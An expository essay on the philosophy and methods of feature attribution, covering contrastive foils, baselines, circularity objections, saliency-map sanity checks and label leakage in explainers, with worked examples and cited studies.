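A system that does not know the foil can also answer for all of them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and plans. A valid foil is an action the agent could have taken instead of the one it did. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons, including that Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If the foil is borrowing a colleague's card, two reasons remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the questioner names no foil, the agent gives every reason that would be part of the answer for at least one valid foil. This works because the program lists only a few possible actions. For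 a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a possible foil, and nearly every word of the prompt would count against at least one of them.

### The foil hidden in a baseline

Even a plain attribution often has a foil that nobody named. Integrated gradients and Shapley values compare the input with a reference, so they explain why the model gave this score rather than the score it would give at the reference. Kumar and colleagues point out that Shapley values, as commonly used, answer the question "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E(f(x))$?", where $E(f(x))$ is the model's average output. People ask for explanations when something surprises them, but the average may not be what anybody expected. If a model gives half of all applicants 0 and the other half 1, the average is ½, a score that no applicant receives.

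Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* how much an attribution depends on the choice of foil. In their example, a removal company's hiring model recommends every man, with a score of 1, and no women, who score 0. In the data, 90 per cent of applicants are men, so the average score is 0.9. To explain a male applicant's score, KernelSHAP fills in missing features from the data and attributes 0.10 to "male". IME fills them in from a uniform distribution, in which half of the applicants are men, and attributes 0.50 to "male". Both attributions are correct, but they use different foils.

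For reference distributions like these two, Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values are an average of the values for each single reference:

$$\phi_i(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\phi_i(x, r)\right]$$

Here $\phi_i(x, r)$ is feature $i$'s Shapley value when the input $x$ is compared with one reference input $r$, and $D$ is the distribution of references. A plain attribution averages the answers to many contrastive questions, which can hide the individual answers. One of their models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The time of day had the largest effect in more than 60 per cent of the single comparisons, but its average score was only 3. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the effects largely cancelled.

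Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references deliberately. If software gives an essay a B+, the student should see it compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, and not with every essay. They applied this to a loan default model that gave a high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all scored 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, these features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, but only the second shows that the other three features mattered.

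Naming a foil does not remove the baseline. The scores in a contrastive version of integrated gradients add up to

$$[S_P(x) - S_Q(x)] - [S_P(\bar{x}) - S_Q(\bar{x})]$$

A network may favour one breed of dog over another even when it sees a blank image. If it favours "greyhound" over "whippet" by 3 on a photograph and by 2 on the blank image, the pixel attributions sum to only 1. They explain why the network favours "greyhound" more on the photograph than on the blank image.

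Good baselines are harder to find for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token, which suits its model because the model was trained to treat that token as missing information. Ordinary language models are not trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token this way. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for explaining long replies, masks the chosen part of the prompt and divides the resulting change in the log-probability of the model's reply among the masked tokens. The reply stays fixed, so the method implicitly explains why that reply is more probable with the real text than with the masks. Other researchers average over many baselines, an approach that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but Merrick and Taly's bicycle example shows that it can also cancel real effects.

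In medicine, some researchers use a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that with a perfect healthy version, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only to the diseased parts of the image, because a pixel that matches its baseline value always scores zero. A heat map of these scores therefore can't locate the disease any better than the baseline does, and whoever made a perfect baseline already knew which pixels to change. The map still shows which of the diseased pixels affected the model's score.

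### Explaining a mistake by comparing it with the right answer

The right answer plays a larger part in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of why language models fail on realistic tasks. The researchers collected mistakes by two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. For each mistake, they first had to find the token where the reply went wrong and another token that would have been better.

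They define the wrong token as the first one where the reply departs from a correct course. Four stronger language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a token, and people checked the proposal where at least two models agreed. On three of the benchmarks, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 per cent. The checkers approved 86 to 97 per cent of the proposals that met the three-place standard.

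The researchers chose as the foil a token that would lead the model back to a correct answer if it replaced the wrong token. They took the highest-ranked such token from the ten that the failing model rated highest at that position. If none of the ten worked, they looked at the top ten of a larger model in the same family, and as a last resort they thought of a token themselves. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, because numerical rounding can shift the difference by about 0.5.

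Most failures did not yield a clean pair of tokens.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Clean pairs | Failures excluded for lack of a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks using apps | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The lack of a foil was the main obstacle on three benchmarks. On EvalPlus, the researchers more often failed to identify the wrong token, which excluded 43.3 per cent of the failures. (Their figures for each stage do not quite add up to the overall rates.)

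### What the comparisons revealed

In the resulting AttnLRP scores, a positive value means that a prompt token favoured the mistake, and a negative value means that it favoured the foil. One user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas. The smaller model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a strongly negative score, but it did not. It did have a clear negative score in the 4-billion-parameter model on the same text.

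This pattern, which the researchers call underweighting a relevant token, was the most common one on all four benchmarks. Less often, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. One coding task asked for the even digits between two numbers, which could be given in either order. The model started its loop at the first number instead of the smaller one, and the heat map showed strong support from an earlier "(a" in the prompt.

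On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone showed what went wrong in most of the clean cases. When it did not, the researchers traced the scores through the network's layers, which sometimes helped. In one case the model should have started a name with angle brackets but wrote "First". The brackets were ahead of "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in later layers and overtook them.

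Mathematics was much harder, and a substantial share of these failures remained unexplained even after the tracing. In one, the model had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and preferred 0 to the correct 1 as the next digit. A score for each token in the prompt cannot show how the network calculated a power, and the researchers think such errors need an analysis of individual neurons. In another failure, most of the support for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text, and hardly any from the reasoning the model had written.

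The researchers also masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures and counted how many they had to mask before the model's first choice changed. It took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. This is evidence that the highest-scoring tokens mattered to the mistake. However, the test counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the model does not then choose the foil.

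Larger models usually corrected the smallest model's mistakes on IFEval, and when they did, the scores of the instruction tokens moved towards the foil. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Some shift towards the foil was bound to happen, because the scores approximately add up to the logit difference, which is negative for a model that prefers the foil. The useful finding is that some of the shift came from the instructions, since it could all have come from other parts of the text.

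### Does knowing the right answer decide the diagnosis?

One can object that this procedure builds its conclusion into the question. Before calculating anything, the researchers have decided that the model made a mistake, where it made it, and what it should have written. (Whether it is circular merely to assume that the model gave the output it gave is a separate matter.)

The objection does not apply to the scores themselves. AttnLRP takes two tokens without information about which is correct, and swapping them changes the sign of every score but not its size. Choosing the comma and "and" as the two tokens did not determine how large a score the word "commas" would get, and its score differed between the two Qwen models. A healthy baseline for a medical scan is more open to the objection, because it determines in advance which pixels can have a score.

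The rule for choosing foils is also a test that can fail, because replacing one token may not restore a correct answer. For many failures, no replacement did. When one does, the researchers learn something they had not assumed, which is that a single token choice was enough to make the reply wrong.

The objection is stronger against the diagnoses people make from the scores. To say that a model "underweighted a relevant token", one must already know which tokens were relevant, which the heat map doesn't show. Two researchers who labelled the patterns independently at first agreed on only 39 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the definitions, their agreement on EvalPlus rose from 58 to 83 per cent. An analyst who knows that the reply should have had no commas will look for the word "commas", and could find an explanation to fit either a high score or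 a low one.

Excluding failures without a clean pair is a more serious problem. The rule keeps mistakes that the model could have avoided by changing one token, which a contrast between two tokens is best able to explain. It excludes replies that went wrong gradually and problems that the model could not solve even with a hint. "Most cases" on GAIA2 therefore means most of the 17 per cent that the rule kept. The researchers relaxed the rule for 12 failures, adding three other foils to each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same, so the explanations did not depend heavily on the choice of foil. Twelve cases are too few to show what would happen with the excluded failures.

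The method also cannot help check a reply when nobody knows whether it is correct. One can still contrast the reply with the runner-up, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the runner-up may be just as wrong.

A broader defence is that changing the foil changes the question, so the answers need not agree. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank it rather than tea. Likewise, contrasting a comma with "and" may give different scores from contrasting it with a full stop, but that difference does not make either explanation wrong.

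This defence works only if the reader of the explanation knows which question it answers. The loan applicant who sees a score of 0.00 for income will probably conclude that income did not matter, and will not guess that the comparison was with all applicants, most of whom the lender also refused. A lender that chooses the references can choose ones that make an awkward feature look unimportant. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work, Fool SHAP, in which manipulated reference data substantially distorted Shapley explanations. Lenders could prevent some of this by stating the comparison alongside the scores and letting the applicant ask for a different one.

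## Is it circular to explain an output that the method has been told?

Choosing a foil often takes knowledge of the model's answer, but even a plain heat map starts from an output that somebody has typed in. The simplest charge of circularity concerns that step:

1. An attribution method cannot run until somebody gives it a target output.
2. The target is the output that the model has already produced.
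3. An explanation that assumes its conclusion explains nothing.
4. Therefore a feature attribution explains nothing.

Nobody disputes that the method needs a target, but it is much less clear that the target has to be the model's answer, or that taking the answer as given means assuming a conclusion.

### Does the method need to know the answer?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as a mapping $\phi(x, f)$, which takes only an input $x$ and a function $f$. The function can be the score of any output, not just the highest-scoring one, as with the six emotions in the Interpreto demonstration, so the method doesn't need information about which output scored highest.

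In the toy classifier with the logits 3 fur + 2 snout for "dog", 3 fur for "cat" and 0 for "car", gradient times input gives these scores for an image with both features:

| Target | Fur | Snout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can fill in this table without knowing the model's answer, and then read the answer off it. All three logits are 0 for a blank image, so by completeness each row adds up to that output's logit, and "dog" has the largest. (If the baseline logits were not zero, we would have to add them back.) A single row isn't enough, because the scores 3 and 2 only show that the "dog" logit is 5, which could be the highest of the three or the lowest.

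So the model's answer usually only determines which row people look at, because they tend to ask about the output they got. The row also contains information that the output does not. Otherwise, models that gave the same answer would get the same attributions, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) is about accurate models whose attributions differ. It criticises auditors who pick an accurate model and report its Shapley values without checking whether another accurate model would have explained the decision differently.

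Critics also object that the explanation comes after the answer. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes models that instead compute an attribution for each feature first, then compute the output from the attributions with a simple function. The toy classifier could work this way, since each logit is the sum of its row. An ordinary deep network doesn't use attributions to produce its answer, so on this view there is no explanation to recover afterwards. This is a serious worry about faithfulness, but it doesn't make the method circular, because an explanation produced after the answer can be wrong without assuming what it explains.

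### Taking a fact for granted and giving it as a reason

Like van Fraassen, Lipton notes that anyone who asks why E happened rather than F takes for granted that E happened and F did not. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel separates such questions from requests for evidence. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses accepts that they do and wants an explanation, while someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out to sea and asks "Why?" wants grounds for believing it. We can't assume that the hurricane will veer in order to show that it will, but we can assume that planets move in ellipses when we explain why they do.

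A user who requests a heat map for "dog" has usually already seen that the model answered "dog". The heat map explains that answer by pointing to parts of the image, such as the fur and the snout. The explanation would be circular if the answer were also among the reasons. Hempel illustrates this mistake with soap bubbles that grew and then shrank under upturned glasses. "The bubbles first expanded and then receded, so the bubbles first expanded" is a valid deduction, but it explains nothing. "The network answered 'dog' because 'dog' had the highest score" is nearly as bad, because a classifier's answer is by definition the class with the highest score.

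In harder cases, the fact to be explained is the main evidence for the explanation. Hempel calls these explanations self-evidencing. For example, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that the star's atmosphere contains hydrogen, helium and calcium, which absorb light at the wavelengths where the lines appear. The lines may be the only evidence that the elements are there. Hempel denies that this makes the explanation circular. The lines support one of its premises but are not themselves a premise, and nobody is using the explanation to prove that the lines exist.

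Lipton (2005), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives a similar example. The speed at which a galaxy moves away from us explains why its light shifts towards red, and astronomers work out the speed from the shift. He finds the circularity curious but "apparently benign", and thinks much of our reasoning works this way.

The scores in the toy classifier are not even self-evidencing, since they follow from the weights and we could calculate them without knowing which output the classifier chose. People's interpretations of heat maps, however, can be self-evidencing. Suppose someone says that the network that labelled the octopus "eel" mistook an arm for an eel's body. Their only evidence may be the label "eel" and a bright patch on the arm in the heat map.

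Hempel warns that a self-evidencing explanation may rest on poor support. His example is a man who develops skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation, though most people exposed to it don't. We can explain his cancer by saying he was unusually sensitive to radiation, but we can't check that claim independently if the only test for sensitivity is whether a person gets cancer. A network is easier to test than a patient, because we can show it other pictures with octopus arms and see whether it answers "eel" again.

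### Could the explanation have been a prediction?

Hempel also requires more of an explanation than that it not be circular. An acceptable answer to "Why did X happen?" must contain information that would have given us good reason to expect X, had we known it in time. One of his examples is Torricelli's explanation of why a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. The weight of the air above the well can push the water up only until the water column balances it. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the same explanation predicts a mercury column of a little under two and a half feet, and a shorter one on a mountain, where there is less air overhead. Torricelli confirmed the first prediction, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed the second by carrying a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme.

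A neural network easily satisfies this condition. Its weights serve as the laws, the input supplies the particular facts, and the logits follow by arithmetic. Lipton observes that such complete deductions are enormously difficult for real events, such as Lewis's trip to Monash, but anyone who has a network's weights can produce one by running the model. But that deduction consists of billions of multiplications and is about as little use to us as a complete deduction of the black smoke from the car would be.

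A heat map is short enough to read, but we can no longer deduce the answer from it. The scores 3 and 2 for "dog" do not imply that the model answered "dog". Hempel and the philosopher Michael Scriven disagreed about a similar gap in the case of paresis. Only people with syphilis get paresis, but few of them do, so Scriven argued that a patient's syphilis can explain the paresis although nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that, by the same reasoning, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. Evidence for "dog" is like a ticket, because there is usually evidence for several outputs.

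A foil makes the condition easier to meet. Even if syphilis doesn't explain why Smith fell ill, it can explain why Smith rather than Jones did. In the toy classifier, the "dog" and "cat" logits are equal on a blank image, so a positive total for "dog" rather than "cat" implies that "dog" beats "cat", whether or not we have seen the answer. Lipton calls this advantage of contrastive explanations "sufficiency on the cheap". The explanation doesn't have to show that "dog" also beats "car" or any other answer the model might have given.

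Predicting an output is not enough to explain it, though. Small white spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, let a doctor predict the later symptoms of measles, but the spots do not cause those symptoms. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem with explaining models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Suppose such a model uses age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A simpler model built to imitate it might predict its outputs well from race alone, and we would then wrongly attribute its decisions to race, which the original model never used.

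### When does a circle do harm?

Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, thinks people are too quick to dismiss an argument once they find a circle in it. He wants critics to show what harm the circle does. Some circles produce contradictions, as when someone says "I am lying". Others are harmless, such as two equations that each define one quantity in terms of the other and have exactly one solution.

Some circles fall in between and leave the answer open. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formula of water, and he needed the formula to work out the weights. HO, H₂O and many other formulas all fitted his evidence. He chose HO, and chemists took more than half a century to find the facts that settled the matter. Norton puts begging the question in this group too, because the argument leaves its conclusion undecided, and the harm comes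 from pretending that the argument has settled it.

An attribution method can be circular. Suppose a program scores each pixel by its brightness, then rescales the scores so that they add up to the target's logit minus its value at the baseline. The program satisfies completeness for every network and every target, but its heat map for a given photograph never changes except in scale. The only thing it uses from the network is the number it is supposed to explain, so the charge of circularity would be fair. Checking completeness would not reveal this, just as Dalton's evidence could not rule out the formula HO for water. We have to change the target or the network and see whether the map changes too.

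### Changing the target

Some published methods behave much like the brightness program. Rudin prints two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. Readers would still trust the maps and the model even if the maps were identical for every class and the model were always wrong.

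In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) measured how much a method's map depends on the class it is told to explain. For 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. Some methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The rest, all of which replace the gradient's backward pass with their own rule, scored very close to 1. These included Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero on the way back, and a popular variant of LRP that counts only positive contributions.

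Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens for the LRP variant. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other unit in that lower layer. The table shows how relevance from two different targets moves down the layers.

| | Starting from output 1 | Starting from output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
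| One layer down | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Two layers down | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| Three layers down | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers the target hardly matters. In general, passing relevance through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix, and under this rule no entry of the matrix is negative. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^\top$. Whatever relevance vector $v$ we start with,

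$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

so the map always has the pattern $c$. The target affects only the number in front, and that disappears when software rescales the map for display.

Negative contributions prevent this convergence. If each unit passed 160 per cent straight down and −60 per cent to its neighbour, the difference between the two targets would grow with every layer. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, basic LRP and methods that only edit the input, such as erasure, avoid the problem. Adding a foil does not solve it. When Sixt and colleagues examined a version of LRP that subtracts one class's map from another's, the underlying maps still converged. They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard test pictures contain only one kind of object, and because it is easy to blame the network for an odd explanation.

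Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran a similar test on methods related to Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer into a coarse map. They made maps for each network's two most probable classes and checked whether the top 5 per cent of pixels overlapped by significantly less than half. Grad-CAM passed on only one of four networks, and failed on that one when they used a different layer. Their own method passed on all four. It removes from the target's gradient the component shared with the three classes the network most often confuses with the target.

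Heat maps for different classes can correctly overlap. The two leading classes are often similar, and in the toy classifier "dog" and "cat" share fur as evidence. If a network has two outputs whose logits are opposites, heat maps that ignore the sign will correctly be identical for both. A shared map is harder to defend when the classes are unrelated, such as "husky" and "flute".

### Changing the model

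Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already tested whether the maps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans left the explanations unchanged, they could not depend on the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

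Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so these methods passed. Grad-CAM's maps can therefore depend on the weights while hardly depending on the target. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps looked like the work of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized. But the signs were scrambled, and when the comparison kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

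Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed what a failed check proves. They attributed the failures to the test images. If an image contains one object in the middle, a correct map will highlight the object, and so may the map for a random network. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a method whose maps do not depend on the model cannot explain it, but they think the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

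Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that returned random noise would get an excellent score, since two samples of noise never look alike. Gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its original pattern. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark on the map whatever the upper layers do.

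They also found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient methods in tests that blur the highlighted regions. Several of them had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their point about noise does not depend on that.

These replies weaken the comparison between targets much less. Sixt and colleagues' random-class test did not change the weights, so no partly randomized network complicated the result. The point about noise does apply to the group that scored between 0.4 and 0.8, because noisy maps would differ for any two targets, but it cannot explain maps that are almost identical.

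In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offered a single explanation for why these maps persist when the weights are random. They proved that in a random network with one large hidden layer, methods such as Guided Backpropagation and the positive version of LRP return approximately the input. A ReLU unit is active only when its weights point roughly the same way as the input, so adding up the weights of the active units recovers the input's direction. They therefore read the maps as pictures of the information a network uses rather than scores for its features. On this reading, the maps may still be useful as pictures, but we can no longer claim that they measure how much each pixel contributed to a particular output.

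Researchers still run the check but interpret its results more cautiously. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among fidelity metrics, with refinements such as averaging over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The study treats this as one diagnostic among several and does not reject the method. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depends on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the model's built-in maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

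### What a map for one output can show

Even if a method responds to both the target and the weights, its map for "dog" shows only what raised or lowered the "dog" score, not that the model had to answer "dog". The charge of circularity is right to that extent. If we add a fourth output, "wolf", to the toy classifier, with the logit 4 fur + 2 snout, the same image gets 6 for "wolf" and the classifier's answer changes to "wolf". The feature scores for "dog" are still 3 and 2, so if they explained the answer "dog" before, they would now explain an answer that the model did not give.

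The usual way of displaying maps makes this easy to forget. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, scale every map to run from −1 to 1, so an output with almost no support can get a map as vivid as the highest-scoring output's. They also point out that completeness usually cannot be seen in the picture. Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" only for splitting a prediction into contributions, and treat "explanation" as a broader category that includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. On that usage, "evidence for dog" is a fair caption for the map, but "why the model answered dog" would also require the other outputs' scores, or at least a contrast with the strongest rival.

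If a language model samples its tokens, even the scores for every possible token may not be enough to explain its output. Hempel's condition allows for chance, but only if the explanation makes the event at least reasonably probable. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 5 per cent and the system draws it. An attribution can show which words of the prompt raised its probability to that level. Nothing in the prompt explains why the system wrote that token rather than a likelier one, because the choice between them was random.

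## Can an explanation give the answer away instead of explaining it?

Suppose a program explains a film review classifier by highlighting one word in each review. It highlights the first word whenever the classifier answers "positive" and the last word whenever it answers "negative". If the classifier answers "positive" for the review "The plot drags but I loved every minute", the program highlights "The". Anyone who notices the pattern can tell the classifier's answer without reading the review, but learns nothing about why the classifier gave that answer.

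An explanation can give the answer away if it is made from the output and reveals more about that output than the shown features support. This is called label leakage. If half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, seeing the word leaves the chance of a positive review at 50 per cent. But if a program highlights "The" only in positive reviews, knowing that it highlighted the word raises the chance to 100 per cent. Researchers call this an encoding explanation because the choice of features carries the information. Any test that measures only how well the explanation predicts the output will give this program a perfect score.

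### How a program learns a code

Nobody would write such a program on purpose, but some explainers learn to behave like one. L2X and INVASE, two methods that select features for each input, train a pair of networks together. The selector reads the whole input and picks a few features. The predictor receives only those features, with a mask in place of the others, and tries to predict the label, meaning the correct answer recorded in the data. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

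$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input, and $R(s)$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with the number of features selected. The selector is meant to succeed only by finding the features that matter.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out an easier way for the selector to succeed. Because it sees the whole input, it can classify the input itself and encode its answer in the position of the feature it selects. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the best solution never selects more than one feature. An MNIST picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, more than enough to assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits. L2X learned such a code. It selected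 a single pixel from each picture, and its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time.

A code can also hide a feature that matters. For a patient with chest pain, a troponin blood test indicates whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can show the predictor the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever showing the troponin result, because the choice of image reveals it. The explanation then omits the one feature that mattered for every patient. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which other features are relevant.

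### Testing with random masks

EVAL-X tests for encoding by using a separate network to judge the selected features. This evaluator trains on inputs in which each feature is kept or masked by a coin toss. Because the masks don't depend on the input, the evaluator has no code to learn. With enough training, it estimates how likely each label is given the values of the remaining features.

REAL-X, their explainer, applies the same remedy during training. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector has to satisfy that predictor. To check that this was what made the difference, they also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. These are the results on handwritten digits:

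| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The single pixels L2X selected predicted the digit about as well as guessing among ten. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, the three jointly trained methods scored 52 to 54 per cent under EVAL-X, barely better than chance. On artificial data with a control flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it 24 to 62 per cent of the time and INVASE 38 to 47 per cent.

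Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, averaged 2.29. This is good evidence of plausibility, but the radiologists were judging what a doctor would need, which may differ from what the network used.

### Hiding the evidence against a class

Leakage can occur even without a selector that has learned a code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) distinguishes class-dependent attribution methods, which compute a different attribution for each output, from class-independent methods, which compute one attribution from the input alone. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the usual Shapley values are class-dependent. These methods give low scores to features that count against the chosen class, so a reader who sees only the highest-ranked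 features misses that evidence. For example, a hospital's discharge note might state that a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation for "will be readmitted" leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55 per cent chance of readmission may appear to have an 80 per cent chance.

The problem is worst when the chosen class is the correct label, because the explanation then contains information that the input does not. The proof uses two features, $x_1$, which can be anything between 0 and 1, and $x_2$, which is always ½. The label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The explainer knows the label and shows $x_1$ if its value favours the label, and $x_2$ if not. If $x_1$ is 0.2, the input leaves a 35% chance that the label is 1, but the explainer shows $x_1$ only when the label is 0, so seeing $x_1$ reveals the label.

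| Correct label | Its probability, given both features | Feature shown | Its probability, given only that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | $x_2 = 0.5$ | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.65 | $x_1 = 0.2$ | 0.65 |

With only the selected feature, the correct label never looks less likely than it does with both features, and sometimes it looks more likely. So, averaged over many cases, half of the input predicts the label better than all of it. This matters in practice because researchers often make attribution maps for the correct class.

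Jethani and colleagues prove that a class-independent method cannot do this on average. The explanation depends on the label only through the input, and by a theorem known as the data processing inequality, processing the input cannot add information about the label:

$$I(x; y) \geq I(x_{\text{shown}}; y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The limit also covers explanations of the class that the model predicts, because the input determines the prediction, but it does not rule out codes. The program that highlights first and last words needs only the review and the classifier, so it is class-independent in this sense. Its highlights can be as informative about the label as the full review, but not more.

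An explanation of the predicted class can still mislead in individual cases. In another of their examples, $x_1$ is 1 in 80 per cent of cases and $x_2$ is 1 in 50 per cent. Class 1 is certain when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Otherwise it has a probability of ½, and two other classes share the rest, so the model always predicts class 1. The explainer shows $x_1$ when it is 1, and otherwise shows $x_2$.

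| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Share of cases | Probability of class 1, given both | Feature shown | Probability of class 1, given only that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.50 | $x_1$ | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1.00 | $x_1$ | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.50 | $x_2$ | 0.50 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.50 | $x_2$ | 0.90 |

In half of all cases, the explanation makes the predicted class look likelier than it is.

Their alternative is a distribution-aware method, which scores features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the labels at once. One of their versions, SHAP-KL, computes Shapley values in which a set of features $s$ is worth

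$$v_x(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_s)\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the features in $s$ give the same probabilities as the whole input, and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. "Denies" would score well here because leaving it out changes the probabilities greatly.

They compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. An evaluator trained on random masks measured how well the top-ranked features predicted the label. When the class-dependent methods explained the correct label, many of them beat the full input on all three datasets. Part of that could be evaluator error, since the evaluator may work better with fewer features. But SHAP-KL and a faster version of it, which in theory can't beat the full input, did so only slightly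 and on one dataset each, which gives an idea of the size of that error. The class-dependent methods beat the full input by more, so leakage is probably the main cause.

The advantage of distribution-aware methods mostly disappeared when the other methods explained the predicted class instead. The scores below are average log-probabilities of the correct label as features are added in order of rank, so scores closer to zero are better.

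| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best class-dependent method |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
| Retina photographs | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −1.443 (integrated gradients) |
| Discharge notes | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and SHAP-S) |

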